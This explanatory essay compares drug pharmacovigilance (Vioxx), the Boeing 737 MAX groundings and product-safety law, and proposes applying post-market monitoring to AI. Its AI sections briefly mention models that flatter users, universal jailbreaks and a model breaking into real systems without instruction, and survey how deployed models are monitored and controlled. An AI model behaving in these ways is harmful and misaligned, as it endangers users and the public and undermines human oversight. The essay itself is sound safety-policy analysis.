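Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in November 2004 that Merck's original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. A side effect that none of 5,000 patients had could still affect up to 6 in 10,000, by the rule of three. Trials are also usually shorter than the treatment that follows, so they can miss harms that take years to develop.

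A drug that makes a common illness more common is hard to catch for a different reason, which is that the extra cases could be due to chance. Suppose a company gives 5,000 patients a new drug and 5,000 an old one for three months, and that such patients normally have eight heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. About ten heart attacks would be expected in each group. If the new drug doubled the risk, its group would have about 20, but chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in ten. Researchers conventionally want that probability to be below one in 20 before they attribute the gap to the drug.

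About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Rofecoxib was sold as Vioxx.

### From a report to a signal

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines in use. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to a database, and software searches it for events reported unusually often with one drug. When it finds such a signal, assessors read the individual cases to check, for instance, whether the symptom went away when the patient stopped the drug. They may then look for the same pattern in health records or ask for a new trial. The regulator uses this evidence to decide whether to issue a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it, though it may act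 sooner in an emergency.

The proportional reporting ratio is a common screening measure. If 20 of 1,000 reports on a drug mention a certain event, compared with 200 of 100,000 reports on all other drugs, the shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 10. The usual criteria for a signal are a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which chance would produce less than about 5% of the time. This example meets all three, with a chi-squared value well over 100.

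A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug caused the event, because it compares reports, not patients. Suppose the drug is harmless and two of its 1,000 reports mention the event, the same share as for other drugs. If a news story makes doctors ten times as likely to report that event with this drug, the database will hold 20 such reports out of 1,018, and the ratio will be 9.8. A drug can also have a high ratio because the people who take it were already more likely to fall ill.

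Publicity about the risk increased reports of heart attacks in Vioxx users. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined the World Health Organization's database, which received 2,422 reports of acute heart attacks in Vioxx users. About 93% of the heart attacks happened before the drug was withdrawn, but people reported them only after the risk was known. A conservative estimate of the reporting ratio rose from 2.9 in late 2004 to 48 in 2006, when nobody was taking the drug.

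A low ratio doesn't show that a drug is safe either. For Vioxx, the same measure first crossed its threshold of 2 in the quarter after Merck withdrew the drug. Doctors have little reason to suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack, and by one estimate they and their patients fail to report more than 90% of serious side effects. Patadia and colleagues may also have missed some early reports, because the search terms they list don't include plain "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack.

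### Checking the data every week

Checking the data often helps regulators find a danger early, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst uses the ordinary 5% significance test at 20 evenly spaced points as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

Sequential testing solves this by setting a higher threshold that accounts for all the planned checks. In one method used to monitor vaccines in the United States, the analyst counts the cases so far, *c*, and calculates how many to expect if the vaccine has no effect, *u*. When *c* is larger than *u*, the score is *c* × ln(*c*/*u*) − (*c* − *u*). The alarm goes off if the score ever passes a limit, which is chosen in advance to make the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period 5%.

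If monitoring is due to end when the expected number of cases reaches ten, the limit is about 3.5. Suppose that after some weeks the analyst expects four cases. Ten actual cases would give a score of 3.2, just below the limit, while 11 would give 4.1 and set off the alarm. An analyst who had planned a single check at that point would have needed only nine. Checking every week therefore requires two more cases at this point, but it may let the analyst catch a large risk months before a single final check would.

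Weekly monitoring of this kind found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more fever seizures than separate injections. In 2008, US advisers stopped recommending it over separate injections, but it stayed available. An alarm still needs checking, because the method depends on an accurate expected number. If the analyst sets that number too low, a harmless vaccine will eventually set off the alarm.

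### The VIGOR trial

Merck designed the VIGOR trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx, 50 mg a day. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* that the trial's design did not account for heart problems. Merck completed the trial in March 2000 and gave the FDA the findings in June, according to Senator Charles Grassley (2004).

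The published paper reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and a relative risk of 4.25, which implies four in the naproxen group. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ later explained that three more patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks, and that counting them raised the relative risk to 5.0, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.1. Merck said those three heart attacks occurred after a cut-off date it had set in advance.

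A fixed cut-off date is normally good practice because it stops a company from ending the count when the results look best. But according to a timeline in CMAJ, Merck had given the FDA the three extra cases by August 2000, three months before the paper appeared. In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the paper, criticised the omission in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen). The FDA had made the full count public in February 2001, so the omission misled the journal's readers more than it misled the regulator.

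Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen, which it said had prevented them in the comparison group. VIGOR could not settle this because it had no placebo group. A placebo would have left people with painful arthritis untreated. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 1/5), far more than low-dose aspirin does. But at the lower end of the confidence interval, the required reduction was only 41%, so it was not absurd to think that naproxen had a smaller benefit and chance explained the rest of the difference.

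Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for the naproxen theory. She said the agency and its advisers did not know what had caused the result and decided to put the information on the label. The agency responded to the uncertainty by informing doctors, but it did not limit the drug's use while the cause was unknown.

### Fourteen months to change a label

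The FDA and Merck began negotiating over Vioxx's label in February 2001 and agreed in April 2002, after each had rejected several of the other's proposals. Kweder told senators in 2005 that the FDA had no authority to dictate a label's wording once a drug was on sale, and called the delay a lapse (KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*). The agency could threaten legal proceedings to remove the drug, or ask the health secretary to declare it an "imminent hazard", but had few milder options.

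The new label described the extra heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. It also mentioned an unfinished trial in Alzheimer's patients that had shown no added risk compared with placebo after 14 months.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, thought the agency should have banned the high dose. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), he complained that the FDA had kept the information out of the label's "Warnings" section and that changing the label had not affected how often doctors prescribed the high dose. If he is right about the prescriptions, the FDA had evidence that its response wasn't working and could have tried a stronger one.

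### The APPROVe trial

The decisive evidence came from a trial of whether Vioxx prevents bowel polyps. The trial compared a lower dose, 25 mg a day, with a placebo, so the results could not be explained by a comparison drug protecting the heart. An outside committee reviewed the suspected heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

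In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported cardiovascular events in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx (rofecoxib) and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), and Vioxx added about one event for every 140 patient-years of treatment. The trial's safety board stopped the study. Merck told the FDA on 28 September 2004 that it would withdraw the drug and announced the withdrawal two days later.

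The first analysis suggested that the risk appeared only after 18 months, which would mean that most people who took Vioxx briefly had been safe. But few events happen in the first months of a trial this size, so an early difference is easy to miss. A longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk changed little over time and that the data were consistent with an early increase.

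Kweder credited the withdrawal to the FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. The agency did ask for careful monitoring of heart problems, but Merck was running this trial because it hoped to sell Vioxx for a new use, polyps. Otherwise, the heart risk might have taken even longer to establish.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease (heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths) in the United States. They started from 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. To get the number of extra cases, they multiplied the person-years of use by the normal rate of heart disease, then by the relative risk minus one. For example, if a million people took the standard dose for a year and 8,000 would have had a heart attack anyway, a relative risk of 2 would mean 8,000 extra heart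 attacks. At the high dose, a relative risk of 5 would mean 32,000 extra.

Both relative risks came from Merck's own trials, and the figure of 5 is very uncertain. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), a study by Graham's team, compared Vioxx with a rival drug, Celebrex, in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. It put the relative risk at 3.58 for high doses and 1.47 for standard ones. If prescriptions for both doses lasted equally long, using those figures would cut the estimate by about 45%, to between 48,000 and 77,000. An earlier report by Graham estimated nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative.

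The Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports that Merck's chief executive, Ray Gilmartin, told the Senate that nobody could estimate the number of events from the available data. He was right that no exact figure was possible. But even by Graham's lowest estimate, the result was a disaster, because so many people took Vioxx that a fairly small increase in a common illness was enough to cause one.

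### When could the FDA have acted?

A rule that required less certainty would have triggered action in the second half of 2000. The table lists what was known or could have been known, and a response that each finding might have justified.

| Date | Evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | VIGOR: five times as many heart attacks as with naproxen | Prominent warning, and a stop to long-term use of the high dose |
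| End of 2000 | All trials pooled: relative risk about 2.3, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.3 | Use only where other painkillers are unsuitable, and an urgent heart study |
| May 2001 to May 2002 | Higher risk visible in British health records, had anyone looked | Tighter restriction or suspension |
| August 2004 | Kaiser study: higher risk than with Celebrex | Suspension |
| September 2004 | APPROVe: nearly double the risk with placebo | Withdrawal |

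Graham blamed the FDA's statistical standard, under which, he said, a drug counts as safe until someone shows with 95% certainty that it is not. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, because a 95% confidence level is not a 95% probability that the drug is dangerous. But his point about the burden of proof was good, since a small study can easily fail to reach that level even when the danger is real.

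The British records show how much the standard of evidence can matter. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. After two years of sales, the relative risk for current users was 1.48, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 2.32, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. After three years, the relative risk was 1.46 and statistically significant. The extra year of data hardly changed the estimate but made it more certain.

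A second method, which compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with their earlier use, gave a clear result after two years. Its early figure of 3.94 is probably too high. Vioxx was new and its use was growing, so patients were more likely to be taking it just before the event than earlier, whether or not it harmed them.

VIGOR had already passed the 95% test, however. The FDA hesitated because the result had a second possible explanation, which a stricter or looser statistical rule would not have ruled out. The agency had no rule for which explanation to assume while it waited. If it had provisionally assumed that Vioxx was harmful and naproxen was not protective, and been wrong, patients who switched to other drugs would have had more stomach ulcers. That harm would have been much smaller if the FDA had limited the high dose than if the drug had been fully withdrawn.

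Other studies suggest that regulators in Europe and the United States could have detected the danger even earlier. Patadia and colleagues found a relative risk of 4.5 in European health records from the third quarter of 2000. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital admissions for heart attacks rose within eight months of the launch. Both findings deserve some caution because the European analysis did not adjust for patients' other risks, and the second study compared two trends without following individual patients. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to look for, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had to pick out this pair from thousands.

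### What changed in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA more options between negotiating with a company and removing its drug from the market. The FDA can now order a company to study a newly suspected risk after approval. It can also order a label change if talks fail, with deadlines that add up to about three months unless the agency extends them. For riskier drugs, it can require safety programmes that, for example, allow only certified doctors to prescribe the drug or require patients to have regular blood tests.

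The European Union has a similar range of measures. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee assesses the evidence, and the European Commission or national authorities make the binding decision.

| Response | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Order a label change, including a boxed warning | Change the product information and write to doctors |
| Find out more | Order a study or trial | Require a safety study |
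| Restrict | Limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug | Narrow the approved uses or attach conditions |
| Stop | Withdraw approval after offering a hearing, or suspend at once for an imminent hazard | Suspend or revoke the authorisation, with urgent national suspensions in the meantime |

Only the health secretary can suspend a drug as an imminent hazard, as the secretary did in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug. Companies usually withdraw a drug when the FDA asks. After Vioxx was withdrawn, an FDA committee recommended that Pfizer's similar drugs Celebrex and Bextra stay on sale with boxed warnings and without advertising to consumers. The agency later asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, according to *Getting It Right*.

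Milder measures can also delay a necessary withdrawal. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. Graham said the FDA spent the intervening period on safety measures that didn't work, although safer drugs were available. A restriction therefore needs a deadline for checking whether it has reduced the harm.

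Graham also objected that the office that had approved a drug decided what to do when it proved dangerous, while his own office could only try to persuade the approving office. He described the same conflict when the FDA considered bringing back Lotronex, a bowel drug withdrawn over severe side effects. He said a manager from the approving office removed material from a safety reviewer's presentation the day before a public meeting. Merck never brought Vioxx back. The FDA had wanted the company to answer its concerns about heart risk and would have held another advisory meeting before allowing the drug's return, according to the Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Re-Approval Standards Outlined In FDA Memo*.

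### Copying the system for AI

Several proposals in 2026 used drug monitoring as a model. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, August 2026) discussed "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during intense chatbot use, and suggested that regulators such as the UK's medicines agency could log mental health harms linked to chatbots. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) called for outside monitoring of AI systems after release and described drug surveillance as the closest precedent for tracking harms that build up slowly.

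A log of harms would need a case definition. Doctors can confirm a heart attack with a blood test, but they have no agreed criteria for AI psychosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues warn against treating it as an established illness too early. The log would also need a comparison rate showing how often psychosis occurs without chatbots. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so a group of 800 million would include about 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect.

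The same problem affects the count of AI incidents, which Williams and Scurrell say rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. They interpret the increase as a sign that AI is spreading faster than people are learning to make it safe. They may be right, but wider use or more press attention would also raise the count, as publicity raised the number of Vioxx reports.

#### Exposure

Drug regulators can estimate how many people take a medicine from prescriptions. For AI, the developer holds the usage figures, and once a model's weights are public, nobody knows how many people use it. A reporting ratio partly avoids this problem because it needs only the reports. But it works only if people know which model and version they were using, and most users don't. Developers could easily fix that by attaching a version number to every conversation, as vaccine makers print a batch number on each vial.

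Developers can run an A/B test in days, which gives them a great advantage over drug companies. If a fault occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, about 235,000 conversations with each of two versions would usually be enough to detect that the rate has doubled in one of them. A large chatbot service handles that many very quickly. The method works for faults that appear in the text, such as flattery. It won't reveal that a user later went to hospital. To detect harms like that, somebody would have to link usage data with medical records, which raises privacy problems.

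#### Turnover

The danger of Vioxx took two years to show up in British health records, while OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months. A model may therefore be replaced before a slow harm it causes becomes visible. Regulators could pool data from related versions, as they did when they examined Celebrex and Bextra after Vioxx. But pooling would hide a fault present in only one update, and a model can change under the same name, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same for as long as it is on sale. Sequential testing suits changing models better. A developer could use the previous version's complaint rate to calculate how many complaints to expect, then compare the actual number every day after an update, using an alarm threshold adjusted for the repeated checks.

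#### Deliberate misuse

Misuse of an AI model is harder to track than a drug's side effects because attackers try to avoid detection. A criminal who uses a model to write malware won't report it, and the victim often can't. Attackers also change their methods after a fix, so last month's rate of misuse is a poor predictor of next month's.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that 15 use technology that large providers already run. This assessment assumes that the company cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. No method was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. User reports of misuse can therefore supplement the developer's own searches and outside attempts to break the safeguards, but can't replace them.

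#### Single catastrophic events

A rule that waits for three reports makes no sense if the first report could be of a deadly epidemic. Drug regulators already make some exceptions. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of serious events that medicines often cause, such as liver failure, and its staff review even a single report of such an event, whatever the ratio.

An AI regulator could keep a similar list, including a universal jailbreak of a model that can help build weapons, or a model that breaks into real systems without being instructed to. A report of liver failure comes after a patient has been harmed, but the AI list would have to count a verified demonstration of a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed. The regulator would then need powers like those of 2007 to act on it, including the power to restrict distribution. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 to selected organisations,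 but it chose that restriction itself and could relax it.

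## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots about the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. The fix wasn't ready on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time, whereas the FDA had few options with Vioxx between negotiating and removing the drug.

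### How a dangerous aircraft met the rules

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to pitch up when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high "angle of attack"). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when it didn't need to. Pilots could reverse this with a switch, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed again.

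*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, is the most detailed account of how MCAS passed certification. Boeing assumed that pilots would need only four seconds to respond if MCAS misfired. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

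In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful but did not redo its earlier analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. It also judged repeated misfires to be no worse than a single one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

The FAA was badly placed to catch these mistakes. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the agency, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw Boeing's system, according to the FAA's written answers in a 2019 U.S. House hearing record. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The agency's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

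After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed this history and found no breach of the rules. The committee's Democrats concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, because an aircraft that complied with it had crashed twice in less than five months. Its senior Republicans stressed that the FAA had followed its process but agreed its assumptions should be reexamined, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves & Graves Statement*. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model with weak tools, then giving it stronger ones before launch and counting on users to catch its errors.

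### The warning to pilots

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. It listed the signs of a false sensor reading and told crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which they switch off the motor that moves the tail. The FAA (2020) described the directive as an interim action.

Neither the directive nor a bulletin Boeing had sent the day before mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later explained that the name was not in pilots' manuals and might confuse pilots in an emergency. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the name out of a checklist, but it doesn't explain why the agency could not describe the system to pilots separately. Three weeks later, an official of the American Airlines pilots' union told Boeing that the Lion Air crew "didn't even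 know the damn system was on the airplane".

Better wording might not have been enough. One faulty sensor set off several alarms at once, including violent shaking of the control column, and the pilots had to work out which mattered. The House committee cites a 2016 dissertation that found pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after being startled.

### How the FAA arrived at 15 crashes

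In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated what would happen if the directive stayed in force but nobody fixed MCAS. Such estimates multiply the expected number of faults by the chance that a fault causes a crash and by the deaths per crash. The analysts assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that they expected the other 99 to react successfully within ten seconds. They projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

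At a failure rate of one crew in 100, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 emergencies. If ten crews in 100 failed, those emergencies would cause 154 crashes. The estimate therefore depended on a failure rate that the analysts had not measured, and the Columbian describes their method as using subjective judgements in place of data.

The Lion Air crash itself suggested that the estimate was too low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Boeing had delivered roughly 240 aircraft by the time of the crash, 17 months after the first passenger flight. If deliveries were steady, those aircraft had flown for about 170 years in total, and the chance of a crash was about 2%. Either Lion Air had been extremely unlucky, the directive had since made the aircraft far safer, or the estimate was wrong. Bad luck was possible,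 since regulators make these calculations for aircraft that have had accidents. But the FAA had not tested how much the directive helped.

### Why the fleet kept flying

The House committee presents the estimate as one fatal crash every two years, but that is an average for the full future fleet. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until then, the same estimate gives about a one in 40 chance that one of them would crash. On its risk form, reproduced in the hearing record, the FAA called the fleet risk "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" in the meantime.

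Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, said the agency had made the estimate to help decide how quickly to require a fix, according to FlightGlobal. He also defended the decision not to ground the fleet in December, testifying that the agency had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported. Boeing took the same view.

This position was coherent, but it relied on the same untested assumption about pilots. If 10% of crews failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 22%. A one-in-40 chance of killing everyone on an airliner is also high for a known fault. Boeing's safety board had classed the problem as a safety issue on 15 November, after judging that a wrong crew response could cause the loss of an aircraft more often than once in a billion flights.

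The risk also grew during the wait for a fix. In late November, Boeing told the pilots' union that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", but it was still unfinished in March, by which time Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, for a total of 387. In February, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". He later told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. According to Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*, an independent review said that senior FAA leaders must understand the results of such analyses, and that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method.

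### Three days in March

After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Ten national authorities had done so by 12 March. Canada followed the next day, which left the United States as the last major user, according to a Washington Post report cited in the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

| March 2019 | Evidence | Decisions |
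|---|---|---|
| 10th | Crash minutes after take-off, with partial tracking data | None by the FAA |
| 11th | Press reports of similarities to Lion Air, and more tracking data | FAA lets flights continue |
| 12th | Unfinished FAA analysis suggests a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days | China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore have grounded the aircraft, but the FAA sees "no basis" to |
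| 13th | Satellite data resemble the Lion Air flight, and wreckage shows that MCAS could have been active | Canada grounds the aircraft, then the United States |

The FAA said on 12 March that its review had found no systemic problem and that no other authority had given it data that would justify action. A part found at the crash site showed that the wing flaps had been retracted, which mattered because MCAS worked only with the flaps in that position. Bahrami recommended a grounding as soon as he saw this evidence.

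The FAA's caution had some basis. Two accidents in five months do not have to share a cause. In *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, Phelps quotes the transport department's inspector general, who found that the first tracking data were too crude to compare with the Lion Air records. Early information about the aircraft's configuration had also suggested that MCAS might not be involved. A regulator that grounds an aircraft because of a mistaken theory may also misdirect its search for the fault.

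But FAA engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft, according to Amelia Walsh, a pilot who writes for Flying magazine. If the 25% figure reported by David Shepardson of Reuters applied to all 387 aircraft, one more crash had raised the estimated number of crashes per aircraft-year to about 40 times the December estimate.

Even at that rate, waiting one more day added only about half a percentage point to the chance of a crash. The four months after the Lion Air crash carried far more risk than the three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, although the three days drew much of the criticism. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its usual process when it waited for detailed data in March, but called that process outdated.

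### What Boeing had to show before the aircraft returned

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. It had identified seven issues for Boeing and the sensor manufacturer to address. MCAS now had to compare readings from both sensors, act only once each time they detected a steep angle, and leave the pilots enough control to recover. Boeing also had to fix the light that warned pilots when the sensors disagreed, because it had not worked on more than 80% of the fleet. Airlines had to test the sensors on every aircraft, and pilots needed new training.

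The most important condition was that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew followed an emergency procedure. The original certificate and the interim directive had both relied on a quick response. When Boeing and the FAA rechecked the whole system against the new standard, they found another, extremely unlikely computer failure that also required a fast response and that fixing only the faulty sensor would have left in place. Boeing added a monitor to catch it.

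FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification examined Boeing's changes, and foreign regulators made their own assessments. The review still had a serious weakness, because the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The new design depended less on those reactions, which limits the harm from that influence, but a company should not be able to influence a test of an assumption that has already proved wrong.

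### The door plug in January 2024

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The FAA grounded the 171 affected aircraft within hours. Each aircraft needed an inspection of its bolts, fittings and door plugs, and any necessary repairs, before it could return to service. The FAA also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and gave the company 90 days to outline a plan to fix its quality control, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*.

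The FAA had been under pressure to act sooner, and in 2023 it had accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations on assessing risk and grounding aircraft. But the decision to ground the aircraft this time was also much easier, so it is weak evidence that the FAA had learned to act sooner. The hole in the aircraft left little doubt about what had failed, and nobody could blame the pilots or ask them to prevent it next time. The FAA considered the design safe, so mechanics could clear one aircraft at a time without waiting for new software. A better test of the reforms would be another crash like Lion Air's, with an uncertain cause and a plausible case for pilot error.

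The FAA had not solved its wider problems with Boeing either. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* found those processes ineffective.

A dangerous AI model is usually more like the MCAS problem, because every copy of a version has the same weights. Checking copies one by one would find nothing, so the developer has to change the model or the system around it.

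### When is a warning enough?

A warning can temporarily replace a grounding if the people who receive it can prevent the harm. The FAA could have tested whether pilots could do this by putting ordinary airline crews in simulators, without telling them what was coming, and setting off all the alarms at once. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300 crews without a failure to support its figure of one failure per 100 crews. A much smaller test could still have exposed a serious error in that figure. If the true rate had been ten per 100, a test of 30 crews would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one failure.

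The warning should also have an end date, and exposure to the danger should not grow before then. The FAA could have let existing aircraft fly until the end of January, stopped new deliveries, and required a new decision if Boeing missed its deadline for the fix. This might not have prevented the second crash, since officials could have renewed the permission, but they would have had to explain why a fix expected to take six weeks was taking months.

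For AI, a warning might be enough when a model sometimes gets sums wrong, because users can check them. A warning is much less useful when a model flatters users, since those most affected may be the least likely to notice. It is useless against a jailbreak, because the person who receives the warning may be the attacker.

### The burden of proof after a first failure

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA in effect left the aircraft in service unless someone could show that it was too dangerous to fly, whereas after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing had to show that it was safe. There are good reasons not to shift the burden of proof after every accident. Most accidents have several causes, and the final report on Lion Air took a year. If regulators grounded every aircraft type involved in an accident until they had a full explanation, they would strand passengers and ruin airlines over faults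 that turned out to be trivial. Manufacturers also can't prove that an aircraft will never crash.

In November 2018, however, the FAA knew enough to ask Boeing for evidence on a narrower claim, that ordinary crews could handle a faulty sensor triggering MCAS once they had the directive. Dickson later told Congress that the FAA hadn't known the root cause, but he also wrote that it knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Boeing had the simulators, the engineers and the ten-second result from 2012, while the FAA was still learning how MCAS worked. If the aircraft's permission to fly had depended on evidence that crews could handle the fault, Boeing could not have relied on the FAA's ignorance to keep it in service.

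The same approach would suit a developer that wants to keep selling an AI model after a first serious failure. The developer would need evidence for the specific claim that makes continued use acceptable, such as that a new filter stops the attack or that weaker models can do the same harm. Anthropic tried to show that weaker models could do the same harm as Fable 5, but its tasks were too easy to settle the question. A developer can often run such tests in days, and can offer customers an older model in the meantime, so it has less excuse than Boeing had for exposing the public to the risk while it looks for an answer.

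## Remaining risk, recalls and liability in product safety law

Regulators required Boeing to show that the 737 MAX's remaining risk was low enough, not that the plane could never crash. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after protective measures residual risk. Product law determines who judges whether that risk is acceptable, when they must reassess it, and who pays if their judgment was wrong.

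### How makers of medical devices judge the remaining risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, list the ways the device could hurt someone, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. The manufacturer must then reduce the risks. A safer design is the preferred method, followed by protective measures such as alarms, with warnings as a last resort. If a risk still exceeds the criteria, the manufacturer must show that the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant risks that remain.

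The manufacturer must keep collecting information after the device is sold. If it learns of a hazard it had not recognised, or finds that a risk is too high for the benefits, it must reconsider its earlier judgement and consider what to do about devices already in use.

Suppose a company sells a new infusion pump because it expects one serious overdose per 100,000 uses, compared with three for the older pump that hospitals already have. After 200,000 uses, the company would expect about two overdoses, but hospitals have reported seven. If the estimate were right, there would be only about a 1 in 220 chance of seeing seven or more, so the estimate is almost certainly wrong. The observed rate is 3.5 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.2.

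The company can no longer rely on its original reason for selling the pump, but the pump isn't clearly worse than the old one, whose rate of three is well inside the interval. If hospitals report only half of all overdoses, however, the true rate is probably about seven, more than double the old pump's. So the company needs to find out how many overdoses go unreported before it decides whether to withdraw the pump, and it may have to restrict sales in the meantime.

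An AI developer can compare a new model with its previous one in the same way. But a patient bears most of a pump's risk and gets most of its benefit, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. That makes it much harder to argue that the model's benefits justify its risk.

### The American duty to report a dangerous product

An American toaster manufacturer must report some dangers to the government within a day. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, requires a report within 24 hours once a company has information that reasonably suggests one of its products:

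- has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death
- breaks a safety rule that the agency enforces

A company can be required to report a product safety problem even if nobody has been hurt. It doesn't need to have identified a specific defect or its root cause either, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026).

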